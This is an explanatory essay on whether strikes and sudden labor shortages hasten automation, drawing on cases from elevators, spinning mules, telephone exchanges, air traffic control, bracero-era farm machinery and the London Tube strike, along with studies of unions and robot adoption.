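Riders also feared crime in the elevators, which no one had designed for. By 1963 some young women in New York refused to get into an empty car and waited until half a dozen people were in it. The police had no figures showing a rise in crime, but some newer buildings had put television cameras in the elevators for the doorman to watch. One doorman described seeing a stranger on the screen and throwing him out.

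Elevator operators also guarded the building, a job that automatic doors and better leveling did not replace. Regulators could address this loss in New York's rent-controlled buildings because landlords needed official consent to replace operators. In one case, the rent authorities demanded an extra lobby attendant in return. In *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver* (1957), the court held that the rent administrator could require this because tenants would otherwise lose an essential part of their protection.

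### The self-acting mule

A strike can lead someone to invent a machine without leading many people to buy it. The spinning mule drew out and twisted cotton thread on a long moving carriage. By the 1820s steam or water power did much of the work, but a skilled spinner still had to push the carriage back while guiding the thread onto the spindles. Spinners could therefore stop a mill by striking, and they often did so around Manchester.

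During a strike near Hyde and Stalybridge in the mid-1820s, a group of mill owners asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts for a mule that would wind the thread by itself. Roberts patented one in 1825 and a much better one in 1830. Other inventors had been trying since the 1790s, so someone might have managed it without the strike, but the owners' request set Roberts to work. In a 1982 article, the historian Tine Bruland used the mule and two other textile cases to argue that conflict with workers can steer what engineers invent. This argument applies Hicks's "spur to invention" to strikes instead of high wages.

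The mills then took decades to adopt the self-acting mule. Owners who spun coarse thread bought it in large numbers in the 1830s and 1840s, but many fine-spinning mills kept their hand-operated mules into the 1870s or later because fine thread breaks more easily. The early machines also used more power, which was still expensive. A strike in a fine-spinning mill did not make the machine better at spinning fine thread.

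The new machine did not get rid of the spinners either. According to William Lazonick's 1979 study of the self-acting mule, employers had hoped to do without skilled men but mostly kept one in charge of each pair of mules. These *minders* supervised their own assistants and paid them out of their own earnings, so owners did not have to organize supervision themselves. The minders' union later became one of the strongest in Britain. Owners probably still gained some bargaining power from being able to threaten to buy the machine.

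### AT&T and the telephone operators

AT&T, whose Bell System provided most American telephone service, took most of a century to replace its operators with automatic switches, despite a long series of strikes. An operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889 and offered to sell it to the Bell System, which did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed. Bell's managers valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked making customers do the dialing. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

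*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes part of the delay to equipment that wasn't ready. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service. The machines didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until around 1917. That year the company began advising its subsidiaries to install them in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

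The rest of the business also had to change. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers and dealt with emergencies. Telephone numbers in big cities consisted of an exchange name and four digits. No one could enter the name on a numerical dial until AT&T added letters to it. Telephone companies had to print new directories, replace the telephones and teach the public to dial.

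Feigenbaum and Gross capture this in a small model. Each activity in the firm, such as billing, depends on the common task of switching calls. One unit of an activity costs 1 − β when people do both the activity and the switching, where β is the saving from using the same method for both, whether by hand or by machine. If the firm automates only the switching, it saves α/2 on labor but loses β, so the cost becomes 1 − α/2. If it automates both, the cost is 1 − α − β. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.15, the cost is 0.85 with no machines, 0.90 with only the switching automated and 0.65 with both automated. These costs exclude the price of the machines.

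A firm that rushes to automate only the task its strikers do, without changing the rest of the business, can end up worse off than if it had done nothing. This gives firms a good reason not to automate much in response to a strike, even when the machine works.

City size mattered most in when telephone exchanges changed over to mechanical switching. An exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. If the cost of switching by hand grows with the number of possible connections, it rises with the square of the number of subscribers. The saving from a machine that makes each connection cheaper rises the same way, so a city with ten times the subscribers would save about a hundred times as much. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when each city changed over. By 1940 AT&T and the smaller companies had converted at least part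 of the service in 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample. The share was 79 percent for the next 50, 31 percent for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent for the rest.

Strikes may have had some influence. Operators struck nearly a hundred times between 1900 and 1920, and a strike could shut down almost all of a city's telephone service. In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, a 2022 draft of the same research, Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where operators had a union were about 10 percent more likely to have dial service by 1940, after allowing for city size and workforce. A past strike had a separate effect of similar size, but the estimate was only marginally significant. They write that local adoption was driven mainly by complexity and scale and "possibly also by union pressures". The July 2023 version drops the union result from its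 main text.

The timing is also evidence against the strikes as the cause. The Norfolk exchange opened seven months after switchboard operators in Massachusetts walked out in April 1919, a year in which, according to Mass Moments, a fifth of the country's industrial workers went on strike. But AT&T had made its recommendation two years before.

A shortage of workers did matter, but it built up over years. AT&T insisted on hiring young, white, American-born women, and it was growing so fast that it expected to need most of them in the cities it served. Wartime competition for workers made the shortage worse. The pressure came from AT&T's own growth, though, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that dial service came sooner to cities where more young women already had jobs.

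Britain and Australia, which had state-owned telephone services, provide a rough comparison. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. Neither switched much faster than AT&T, so it seems unlikely that any particular American strike determined the pace.

The handover was slow but orderly. AT&T's standard procedure was to plan for two or three years, hand out dial telephones and directories, teach people to use them, and hire temporary operators for the last months. Engineers then moved the wires to the new equipment, often in minutes. After a changeover in a smaller city, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while the number of managers and quality-control staff rose slightly. Each manager then had fewer people to supervise, the opposite of what tends to happen when an employer automates because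 the staff have walked out.

Some customers never accepted dial telephones. In 1930 the US Senate passed a resolution demanding its manual telephones back. J. P. Morgan refused to dial at all, so the telephone company ran a special line to his office.

The change hurt the existing operators, however orderly it was. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross followed them through the census and found that ten years later they were more likely than comparable workers to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Younger women who would once have become operators mostly found other jobs, in offices and services.

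### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike over pay, hours and retirement, although federal law forbade it. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed the roughly 11,000 who didn't. Few employers have lost so many skilled workers so quickly, and the loss gave the government a strong reason to want machines that could do their jobs.

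The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, had no such machine. Controllers had computers that processed radar and flight data, but people still kept the aircraft apart. The FAA staffed its towers and radar rooms with supervisors, controllers who had stayed at work, and controllers borrowed from the armed forces. It also cut flights, particularly at the busiest airports, and gradually restored them over the next few years as it trained new controllers.

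The FAA kept flying safe by cutting flights, which brought the number of aircraft closer to what the remaining controllers could watch. This was expensive, and the airlines and their passengers bore much of the cost. An employer that has lost half its overseers can also hand more decisions to machines, but the FAA chose to reduce the work instead.

Early in 1982 the FAA published a program to modernize the whole air traffic control system. Its centerpiece, the Advanced Automation System, would replace the controllers' workstations and the computers behind them. In later stages, software would help plan conflict-free routes so that each controller could handle more aircraft. The agency had been thinking about new computers before the strike, so the strike was not the only reason for the plan, but it made the prospect of needing fewer controllers more attractive.

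IBM won the main contract in 1988. By 1994 the expected cost had risen from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, expected delays of eight years or more. The FAA cancelled parts of the system that year and cut back the rest. The auditors found that the agency had underestimated how hard the software would be to write, had kept changing its requirements and had supervised its contractor badly.

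Some of the requirements were strict for good reason. The most important functions could be unavailable for only about three seconds a year, because aircraft in flight can't wait for a computer to restart. That standard was still necessary despite the staff shortage, and the system was no easier to build because it was badly wanted.

Thirteen years after the strike, people were still controlling air traffic. This was a clear case of readiness-limited delay, because the technology was still not ready despite a severe shock, presidential backing and billions of dollars in funding.

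### Four cases, three questions

| | Did the shock speed up adoption? | Was the machine ready? | What happened afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York elevators, 1945 | Perhaps by a few years | Not for busy offices until about 1950 | Owners kept automatic cars because they saved wages |
| Self-acting mule, 1820s | It prompted the invention, but adoption took decades | For coarse thread long before fine thread | Mills kept the machine and also the minders |
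| Telephone exchanges, 1900–1920 | Little, if at all | From about 1917, in large cities | Dialing stayed, and most local operators lost their jobs |
| Air traffic control, 1981 | No | No | The FAA trained new controllers |

None of these strikes put an unready machine in charge of people's safety. This was partly because of good judgment, as when the FAA cut flights, and partly because the machines took so long to make and install. A New York landlord in September 1945 could not have bought an automatic elevator for an office tower, and even in 1955 a landlord could not have installed one during a week-long strike. By the time the new equipment arrived, the operators were back at work, engineers had improved the doors, and officials had had time to ask who would watch the lobby.

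Because of the same lag, the strikes did not make people try the machines. New Yorkers who stayed at home or climbed the stairs in 1945 learned nothing about riding without an operator, because their buildings had no automatic elevators. By contrast, employers can often start using software within days, while the strike or emergency is still going on. That gives people a chance to see that it works, but it also removes the months or years in which somebody might have discovered that it fails.

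## Natural experiments: sudden labor shortages and forced trials

In 1966 a US Senate report concluded that excluding Mexican farm workers had raised farm pay, because wages in California, Arizona and Texas rose over the following year. The same report listed similar increases in dozens of states that the exclusion did not affect. A natural experiment avoids this mistake by using places that a shock hit lightly or not at all to estimate what would have happened without it.

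### The end of the bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, usually for between six weeks and six months. Their number peaked at about 460,000 in 1956. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration made braceros less attractive to hire by raising the wage farmers had to pay them, and the program ended on December 31, 1964. About 179,000 came in its last year, so the final cut was much smaller than the half million that people often quote, but it was still abrupt for the farms that depended on braceros.

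The government wanted the ban to raise the pay of American farm workers. To find out whether it did, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, collected monthly counts of seasonal farm workers in each state from government archives. They grouped the states by the share of those workers who were Mexican in 1955, which farmers' later responses to the ban could not have affected. In six states, including California and Texas, the share was above 20 percent. Some other states had a few braceros, and the rest had none.

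They also calculated that, in a state where braceros made up 30 percent of the seasonal workforce, losing those workers should have raised wages by about 12 percent if farms changed nothing, and by about 3 percent if farms bought more equipment but kept the same methods and crops. The data rule out both predictions. The estimated effect on wages was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and farm wages grew fastest in the states that had never had braceros. There was also no increase in Americans taking farm jobs in the states that lost the most workers. The article by Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) in the *American Economic Review* reached the same conclusion.

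The braceros do not appear to have stayed on illegally in large numbers. Mexican records show 179,298 of them leaving for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 coming back, and US Border Patrol arrests of Mexicans barely rose in the next few years.

Clemens and colleagues think wages didn't rise because growers could manage without the missing workers. Suppose some farms use a machine and others pick by hand because the two methods cost about the same. When workers become scarce, more farms switch to the machine, so growers don't have to outbid each other for the remaining pickers. Where no machine exists, growers can plant less of the crop.

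### Crops with a machine and crops without one

Tomatoes used more bracero labor in 1964 than any other American crop. A mechanical harvester that roughly doubled the amount one worker could harvest had been available since the late 1950s, but hardly anyone used it. The figures below are for California canning tomatoes and come from Runsten and LeVeen's *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (1981).

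| Year | Share harvested by machine | Weeks of harvest work per 1,000 tons | Tons per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1.3% | 125 | 19.1 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 126 | 21.0 |
| 1965 | 20% | 108 | 20.1 |
| 1966 | 70% | 92 | 19.3 |
| 1967 | 80% | 78 | 17.1 |
| 1968 | 92% | 60 | 21.2 |
| 1969 | 98% | 54 | 21.9 |
| 1970 | 100% | 46 | 23.8 |

The biggest jump came in 1966 rather than 1965, probably because the government let some Mexican contract workers into the 1965 tomato harvest to ease the transition.

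The same source shows that the pay of California's tomato harvesters did rise faster than other farm pay, but only for about as long as it took growers to install the machines. Harvesters' pay jumped by 26 percent between 1964 and 1965, while farm pay across the country rose by about 4 percent. By 1967 the lead had gone, with tomato harvesters earning 35 percent more than in 1960 and American farm workers in general earning 39 percent more.

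Clemens and colleagues use Ohio to judge how fast the harvester would have spread if the braceros had kept coming. Ohio was the only other state with yearly figures, it had almost no braceros, and its growers did not switch to the harvester as quickly. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Ohio growers might have ignored the harvester in any case. Runsten and LeVeen explain that Ohio had smaller farms, different weather and different tomato varieties, and that its canners made juice and soup rather than paste and ketchup.

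Cotton provides another rough comparison. The share of the American upland crop picked by machine rose from 8 percent in 1950 to 78 percent in 1964, and braceros were available throughout those 14 years. The share of tomatoes picked by machine rose from 3.5 to 80 percent in three years. The two crops differ in many ways, but the end of the program seems to have brought the adoption of the tomato harvester forward by several years.

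Statistical comparisons also show that cotton picking and the thinning and weeding of sugar beets mechanized faster in states that had relied more on braceros. The sugar beet result is based on 12 states and only one year of data after the program ended. Machines were already picking most of the cotton by then, so there was less picking left to mechanize.

Asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers and citrus had no comparable machine. Output of the first five fell far in the states that had relied on braceros, relative to other states, and stayed down. The relative output of citrus had started falling after 1962. Tomatoes and cotton had only small, brief dips, while sugar beets, whose machines worked less well without the right seed, had a longer one.

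This split is the most useful result for judging other shocks. The sudden shortage of workers sped up the use of machines that already existed, but where there was no machine, as with lettuce, it mostly reduced production. Growers also adapted without new harvesters. According to Runsten and LeVeen, strawberry growers revived sharecropping, lemon growers reorganized how they hired and managed their pickers, and white asparagus production left California altogether.

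The shortage has to last, too. Runsten and LeVeen report that a large influx of illegal immigrants slowed the spread of machines and herbicides in sugar beets, so that in 1976 people still did 40 percent of the thinning and 90 percent of the hoeing by hand. (They date the influx to the 1960s, earlier than the border arrests suggest.)

### Was the tomato harvester ready?

Labor shortages and strikes during the Second World War led engineers at the University of California to make tomatoes a high priority for mechanization. J. Hanna, a plant breeder there, had started work on a tomato that could withstand machine harvesting, and in 1949 he and the engineers drew up a design for the harvester. They spent the next ten years mainly on the plant, which needed to change more than the machine did.

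Most growers showed little interest in mechanization while braceros were plentiful. In 1959, when debate in Congress suggested that the bracero program might end, the growers' association paid for a "crash program", and the engineers had a prototype in the field that year. They spent the next five years testing and redesigning it with some of the larger growers and the machinery companies. Much of the push therefore came from the threat of a shortage, which left time for testing that an actual shortage would not have allowed.

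Even so, the technology growers bought between 1965 and 1968 was unfinished. The new tomatoes were still too soft and ripened too unevenly, which caused large losses, and breeders solved these problems only after 1970. Yields fell from 21 tons an acre in 1964 to about 17 in 1967 before they recovered (see table). Weather may explain part of the drop. But adoption seems to have been delayed partly because the technology wasn't ready, and the shock led growers to adopt it anyway.

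Damage was limited because the losses fell on the people who had chosen the machine. Growers could see crushed and green fruit the same afternoon and had good reason to complain to the seed company. Canners checked the fruit when it arrived, and they had a veto because their contracts with growers specified the seed. They also had to install equipment for bulk containers and do more washing and sorting. Some offered higher prices for machine-picked tomatoes to encourage the change, while others tried to pay less for them.

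The change was hard on small growers and on the workers. The first harvesters could cover about 100 acres in a season, and in 1964 almost two thirds of California's growers had fewer acres of tomatoes than that. The harvest employed about 50,000 people in 1964 and about 18,000 in 1972.

### New machines and falling farm values

San asks whether the shortage also led people to invent machines. He counts about 2,500 US patents from 1948 to 1985 for harvesting and mowing equipment that mention one of 16 crops. He compares crops by the share of their seasonal work that foreigners did in 1964, which ranged from 2 percent in tobacco to 55 percent in lettuce.

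After 1964, each extra percentage point in a crop's share of foreign labor was associated with about 3.3 percent more patents a year. For a crop whose share was 16 points higher than another's, that means about 70 percent more, or nearly three extra patents a year on an average of four. The effect appeared almost at once, peaked after three or four years, and lasted for at least 15. The early patents must have covered machines that were nearly finished, while the later ones suggest that the shortage also led to new work.

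The shortage seems to have led inventors to focus on saving labor. Harvesting took about half of the labor hours in these crops, and patents for harvesting equipment increased strongly. The increase for cultivating equipment was less than a third as large, and San finds no increase for soil-working equipment. This fits Hicks's idea that scarcity spurs invention.

Individual crops are less tidy than the average. The table shows some of them, with San's totals converted to patents per year.

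| Crop | Foreign share of seasonal work, 1964 | Patents a year, 1948–1964 | Patents a year, 1965–1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 55% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sugarcane | 47% | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Tomatoes | 26% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Citrus | 22% | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Cotton | 4% | 29.1 | 13.2 |
| Potatoes | 4% | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Grapes | 3% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Lettuce, the crop that depended most on foreign workers, gained very little. Sugarcane gained a lot, but Clemens and colleagues note that most of its foreign workers were not Mexican, so the end of the bracero program can't have affected it as much as the 47 percent implies. San finds a smaller but still clear effect when he uses the actual change in the foreign share from 1964 to 1965 instead of the 1964 share.

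Grapes had hardly any foreign workers but the biggest proportional rise in patents. Runsten and LeVeen attribute this to the mechanization of cotton picking. Cotton pickers in California's Central Valley used to arrive two or three weeks early to pick grapes. Once machines picked the cotton, fewer workers came, and efforts to develop a mechanical grape harvester began immediately. If this explanation is right, a shortage in one crop can spread to another that looks unaffected, and comparing crops will understate the effect of the shock.

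Land prices suggest that growers did not end up better off after losing bracero labor. San uses the farm census from 1950 to 1982 to compare land prices in counties that grew a lot of the affected crops with prices in other counties. In states that had used braceros, land in the more exposed counties lost value relative to the rest after 1964 and did not recover. Counties with a similar mix of crops in states without braceros had no such loss. If the shock had ended a needless delay in adopting machines, it should have made farms more valuable, at least once the new machines worked.

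This is good evidence that most growers had used cheap labor because it was more profitable than machines, which only partly made up for its loss. Tomatoes may have been an exception. Runsten and LeVeen cite estimates that the harvester cut costs by $5.41 to $7.47 a ton, compared with a 1965 price of $35 a ton, but part of this saving came from paying the workers who sorted tomatoes on the machine less than the pickers had earned. The land values also cover lettuce and strawberry fields, for which no machine was available.

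Land prices measure only part of the effect. San points out that cheaper food or useful inventions elsewhere could have outweighed the landowners' losses. Land prices also leave out what happened to the braceros, who lost the work.

### The 1927 flood and the 1920s border closure

In the spring of 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees and flooded an enormous area of the American South, where white landowners grew cotton with low-paid Black labor. Many Black families left and did not return. Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu, in *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry. The Black population of the flooded counties dropped at once and remained lower for decades. Over the following years, landowners there expanded their farms and adopted machinery more than landowners in the dry counties did.

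As in the bracero case, landowners had not wanted to mechanize. They tried to keep their workers from leaving, and San notes that the study also found a fall in the value of farmland. This comparison is less clean than the bracero one because a flood does more than drive workers away. An owner who had lost mules and sheds to the water had to buy something new anyway, which may have made it easier to choose a tractor.

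In 1921 and 1924 Congress set immigration quotas by country, which cut arrivals from southern and eastern Europe drastically and those from northwestern Europe much less. New arrivals therefore fell far more in towns whose immigrants had mostly come from Italy or Poland than in towns of Germans and Swedes. Ran Abramitzky, Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and colleagues used this difference to study the effects of the quotas.

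They found that the effect of the immigration quotas depended on what employers could do instead. In cities, Americans from elsewhere in the country and immigrants from Mexico and Canada, whom the quotas didn't cover, replaced the missing Europeans, and the incomes of U.S.-born workers didn't rise. Farmers had more trouble finding replacements and shifted toward methods that used more machinery. Mining, which had relied heavily on immigrants, shrank. Byron Lew and Bruce Cater (2018) compared the two sides of the Canadian border on the northern Great Plains, where the land is similar. Canada had restricted immigration less, and tractors spread faster on the American side.

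The city result is a reason not to assume that a labor shock will lead employers to adopt machines. Employers who can find other workers will often hire them instead, as New York's building owners did during the elevator strike of 1920.

### The London Underground strike of 2014

At 9 p.m. on Tuesday, February 4, 2014, London Underground staff began a 48-hour strike over plans to close ticket offices and cut jobs. The strike closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time. The others stayed open, so many commuters could still get to work by a different route. Service was back to normal by Friday morning.

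Most passengers paid with a card that recorded where and when they entered and left. Larcom and colleagues obtained anonymized records for January 19 to February 15. They selected 18,113 people who had traveled in the morning rush on every normal working day and on at least one strike day, then compared those who had left their usual route during the strike with those who had kept to it.

Commuters who left their usual route during the strike were 5.7 percentage points less likely than the others to make their old journey on a given morning afterwards. In a simpler comparison of about 7,000 people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike, the share who had switched by the last working day in the records was 5.4 points higher among those the strike had pushed off their route. *The upside of London Tube strikes*, a magazine summary by Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015),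 rounds this to one in 20.

One in 20 is at the high end of the estimates. People who tried another route during the strike may like trying things and might have switched more often anyway. The researchers also grouped commuters by whether their usual first or last station had closed, which passengers couldn't choose, and found a gap of 2.6 percentage points. But this method counts commuters as unaffected if only the station where they changed trains had closed, which makes the gap look smaller than it was. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates. The records also stop eight days after normal service returned, so we can't tell from them how many people were still taking the new route in the summer.

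These commuters seem to have missed the better route before the strike partly because the Underground map shows the order of the stations but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for instance, are only 260 meters apart, yet people still take the train between them. Commuters whose home stations were in more distorted parts of the map were more likely to change their habits after the strike. Some evidence suggests that commuters who had been using slower lines were also more likely to change.

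Still, a person can rationally stop looking for a better route if looking costs enough. The standard rule is that someone should try the most promising untested option as long as the cost of trying it, c, is less than the expected gain:

c < ∫ (x − z) dF(x), taken over all x above z.

Here z is the value of the usual route, x is the value of the untested one, and F describes how likely each value of x is. Only values of x above z count, because a commuter can always go back to the usual route.

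Commuters whom the strike forced off their usual route later saved, on average, about 20 seconds more each way than the others, or 40 seconds a day. This average includes the large majority who found no better route. Larcom and colleagues value the saving at about £380, using a study of how much commuting lowers life satisfaction and assuming the gain lasts four years. A fully rational commuter would therefore have refused to try another route only if a single morning's trial cost them more than £380, which is hard to believe. The researchers conclude that people experiment too little. The £380 estimate rests on some rough assumptions, but the conclusion would hold even if it were several times too high.

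The trial also took little time. The strike made each journey about four and a half minutes longer, or 18 minutes over two days of round trips. Saving 40 seconds a day, the average commuter in the affected group would have made up the lost time in 27 working days. But all the savings went to the few who found a better way to commute, while about 95 percent of the group only lost time.

Needless delays therefore occur even among people who repeat the same choice every morning and have a clear interest in getting it right. A two-day disruption ended some of these delays, which supports the hopeful view of shocks. The case also shows that habit and a misleading map can lead people to neglect an alternative they don't distrust.

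We can learn much less from commuters about handing over decisions that affect other people. A commuter who tries a bad route arrives late and takes the old one the next day, with little harm to anyone else. If a hospital lets software decide which patients a doctor sees first, a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, and it is the patient who is harmed.

For a forced trial to show what people prefer, the old option also has to become available again. On February 7 every station was open again, so anyone who kept the new route had chosen it over the old one. The braceros did not come back in 1966, so the fact that tomato growers kept their harvesters is not evidence that they preferred machines.

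### Injuries and supervision

None of these studies measured safety. Clemens and colleagues looked at wages, employment, output and the share of each crop that machines handled, which doesn't distinguish safe machines from dangerous ones. The labor-saving changes after 1964 also included greater use of herbicides and of flame cultivators, which kill weeds by burning them, and these changes could have made farm work safer or more dangerous. San's data on patents and land prices don't show which happened, and the London records contain only stations and times.

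There is a little more evidence on supervision, though it is mostly about supervising workers rather than machines. Before the harvester, growers paid tomato pickers by the amount they picked, which kept them working fast. Runsten and LeVeen explain that a moving belt set the pace on the harvester, so growers could pay by the hour and spend less on supervisors. The crew stood instead of stooping, which may have been easier on their backs, but they had little room to move and sometimes worked at night.

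About 80 percent of the new workforce were women, most of whom checked the machine's work by sorting the tomatoes as they went by. In 1974, strikes at the height of the season won a 50-cent hourly raise, and growers responded by buying electronic sorters that used an electric eye. These handled 19 percent of California's canning tomatoes in 1976, about 35 percent in 1977 and nearly all of them by 1981, eliminating an estimated 12,000 to 14,000 jobs. Growers had replaced the pickers after the first shock but kept people to inspect the tomatoes, and a decade later they replaced the inspectors after another labor dispute. With tomatoes this probably did little harm, since the canneries still examined what arrived.

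The same method could answer the question about safety. Someone with state records of farm injuries for the 1960s could sort the states by their 1955 share of braceros, as Clemens and colleagues did, and see whether injuries rose or fell faster where farms adopted machines quickly.

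## Statistical studies: strikes, unions, recessions and robots

The bracero and Underground studies each follow a single shock. To find out what usually follows a strike, researchers compare many countries over many years. They nearly always measure automation by counting industrial robots, using figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. The federation counts reprogrammable machines that can move along at least three axes and do more than one job, such as the arms that weld car bodies. This definition excludes tomato harvesters, automatic elevators and all software.

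### Do strikes lead to robots?

The most direct test is *The robots strike back* (2026), an article in the journal *Transfer* on 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017. It finds no conclusive evidence that strikes by themselves predict the use of robots. The link seems to depend on how employers and workers normally deal with each other. Strikes are associated with more automation where industrial relations are liberal, meaning that firms and workers settle most things without much regulation or joint decision-making. They are associated with slower uptake where relations are more regulated and cooperative.

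An average close to zero can hide two opposite effects. Suppose that robot adoption R depends on the amount of strike activity S and on an index Z, which runs from 0 in the most liberal country to 1 in the most cooperative:

R = a + bS + cSZ

One more unit of strikes changes adoption by b + cZ. If b is 2 and c is −4 (invented figures), that extra unit raises adoption by 2 in the most liberal country, lowers it by 2 in the most cooperative one and has no effect halfway between them. A researcher who ignored Z and studied an even mix of countries would conclude that strikes have no effect on adoption.

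The *Transfer* result is only a correlation, and with 14 countries in total, each group is small. The countries in the two groups probably differ in other ways too, such as how many cars they make.

Presidente tested the effect of strikes differently in a 2020 version of the paper on holdup. If firms buy robots to protect themselves from stoppages, a fall in robot prices should increase purchases most in the industries that have had the most strikes. Presidente measured strikes before 1995 and robot purchases from 1995 to 2013, so the purchases couldn't have caused the strikes. Few countries record robot prices, so Presidente used US semiconductor prices instead.

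The table shows how many more robots a year an industry bought after a 10 percent fall in that price if its strike activity was one standard deviation above average.

| Measure of strikes before 1995 | All countries | OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| Workers involved | 23 | 59 |
| Number of strikes | 16 | 21 |
| Days lost | 12 | 50 |
| Days lost per worker | No effect | No effect |

The OECD figure for workers involved equals about 14 percent of an average industry's yearly purchases, a substantial effect. But the first three measures are totals, and so is the number of robots. A country with a big manufacturing sector will tend to have more strikers and buy more robots, whatever its labor relations. The only measure that adjusts for size shows no relationship. Presidente suggests that this measure may be inaccurate because it combines administrative records of strikes with survey estimates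 of employment. That is possible, but industry size could explain the pattern just as well.

The strike records cover only five broad sectors, one of which is all of manufacturing, so the test can't show differences between industries such as carmaking and baking. The result for the number of strikes is also no longer statistically significant under a stricter assumption about how errors within a country are related. Overall, this is weak evidence that strikes lead to greater use of robots.

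### Strong unions and many robots

The 2022 version of Presidente's paper bases its main test on sunk costs instead. It covers 18 industries in 35 OECD countries from 1993 to 2015. To estimate how much of its investment an industry could recover, Presidente used the share of equipment that American firms in that industry bought second-hand in 1994. Carmakers and chemical companies bought little, which suggests that their equipment is hard to resell. Construction firms bought the most. Presidente uses the United States only for this measure and leaves it out of the comparison.

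In industries with high sunk costs, labor-friendly institutions are associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots a year per thousand workers. This holds for constitutional labor rights, strong employee representation and the share of workers covered by union agreements, but not for the share who belong to a union, where the estimate is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Presidente warns that the data are too broad to establish causation or rule out other explanations.

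The 2020 version also compares whole countries. Depending on the measure, labor institutions account for between 10 and 34 percent of the differences in how fast countries added robots. Population aging accounts for more in every comparison. An aging workforce makes workers scarce over decades, so this slow scarcity seems to matter at least as much as bargaining power.

Presidente's findings and the *Transfer* study could both be right, because Presidente's main test concerns institutions that last for decades, while the *Transfer* study concerns strikes. A country with strong worker representation can also have many robots, and a strike there can still delay the next installation.

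The studies disagree about the reason. If firms buy robots because workers could hold them up, a strike should make firms in every country more aware of that risk, and those in countries with cooperative labour relations should also buy more robots. The *Transfer* study finds that these firms slow their adoption of robots instead.

### When workers have a say

*Conflict or cooperation* (Van Overbeke, 2023) offers an explanation that fits the *Transfer* result better. It covers 25 OECD countries from 1993 to 2017 and finds that industries have more robots where employers and workers have permanent bodies for bargaining with each other. In a summary of the article, Van Overbeke argues that each side has something the other needs. Workers know how the job is really done and can learn to run the new machines, while employers can promise that nobody will lose their job. Permanent bargaining bodies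 make such promises believable.

On this view, a strike in a cooperative country is a sign that the bargain between employers and workers has broken down, so it makes sense for an employer to hold off on automating. In a liberal country there was no such bargain to lose, so the employer has more reason to automate.

Van Overbeke also found that robots were not associated with a fall in working hours or in workers' share of income in the more cooperative economies. In more liberal economies, such as the United States, robots seemed to reduce workers' share. If employers everywhere bought robots mainly to weaken their workers, the share should have fallen in both groups.

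Evidence from individual workplaces supports the same conclusion. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) uses a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 European workplaces in 28 countries. About 7 percent of all workplaces used robots, compared with 12 percent of those with a works council, union or similar body. Much of this gap reflects differences in size, industry and country. After adjusting for these, workplaces with such a body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics software, which the study treats as a form of AI.

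The survey asked about strikes and other industrial action over the previous three years, so Belloc and colleagues could check whether conflict explained the link. It didn't. Workplaces where managers described relations with staff as poor were, if anything, less likely to use robots. The link with representation disappeared once the researchers allowed for how much influence employees had over training, the organization of work or working hours. Presidente cites this study as support, and it does agree that stronger representation goes with more robots. But it gives little support to the idea that firms buy them out of fear of their workers. (Belloc and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect either.)

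The most detailed study, *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), covers German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. It matches production workers in these plants with similar workers in plants that had never used robots, then compares plants with and without a works council. German workers can elect a council in plants with at least five permanent employees. The council has a say over working hours and monitoring, and it can block a dismissal unless a court overrules it. The matched sample contains 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

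In plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay if the plant installed robots than if it didn't, but robots made no such difference in plants without a council. Workers over 55 benefited most, because people who lose a job at that age have more trouble finding another. For workers in routine manual jobs, wages were about 3.5 percent higher with a council, mostly because it prevented pay cuts.

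Findeisen and colleagues also compared the 187 adopting plants for which they had details of the machines. Councils did not make adoption less likely, and the plants had about the same number of robots per worker. But plants with councils had a share of "cage robots" about 17 points higher. These are large, productive machines that have to stand behind a fence so that they don't injure anyone. Plants with councils also trained more people when the robots arrived:

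| | Before adoption | During adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra share of staff in training, plants with a council | 5 points | 15 points | 7 points |
| Extra output per worker, plants with a council (log points) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Only the training gap during adoption and the productivity gap afterwards are statistically clear. The plants with councils may also have been better run to begin with, and Findeisen and colleagues present this part of the study as descriptive.

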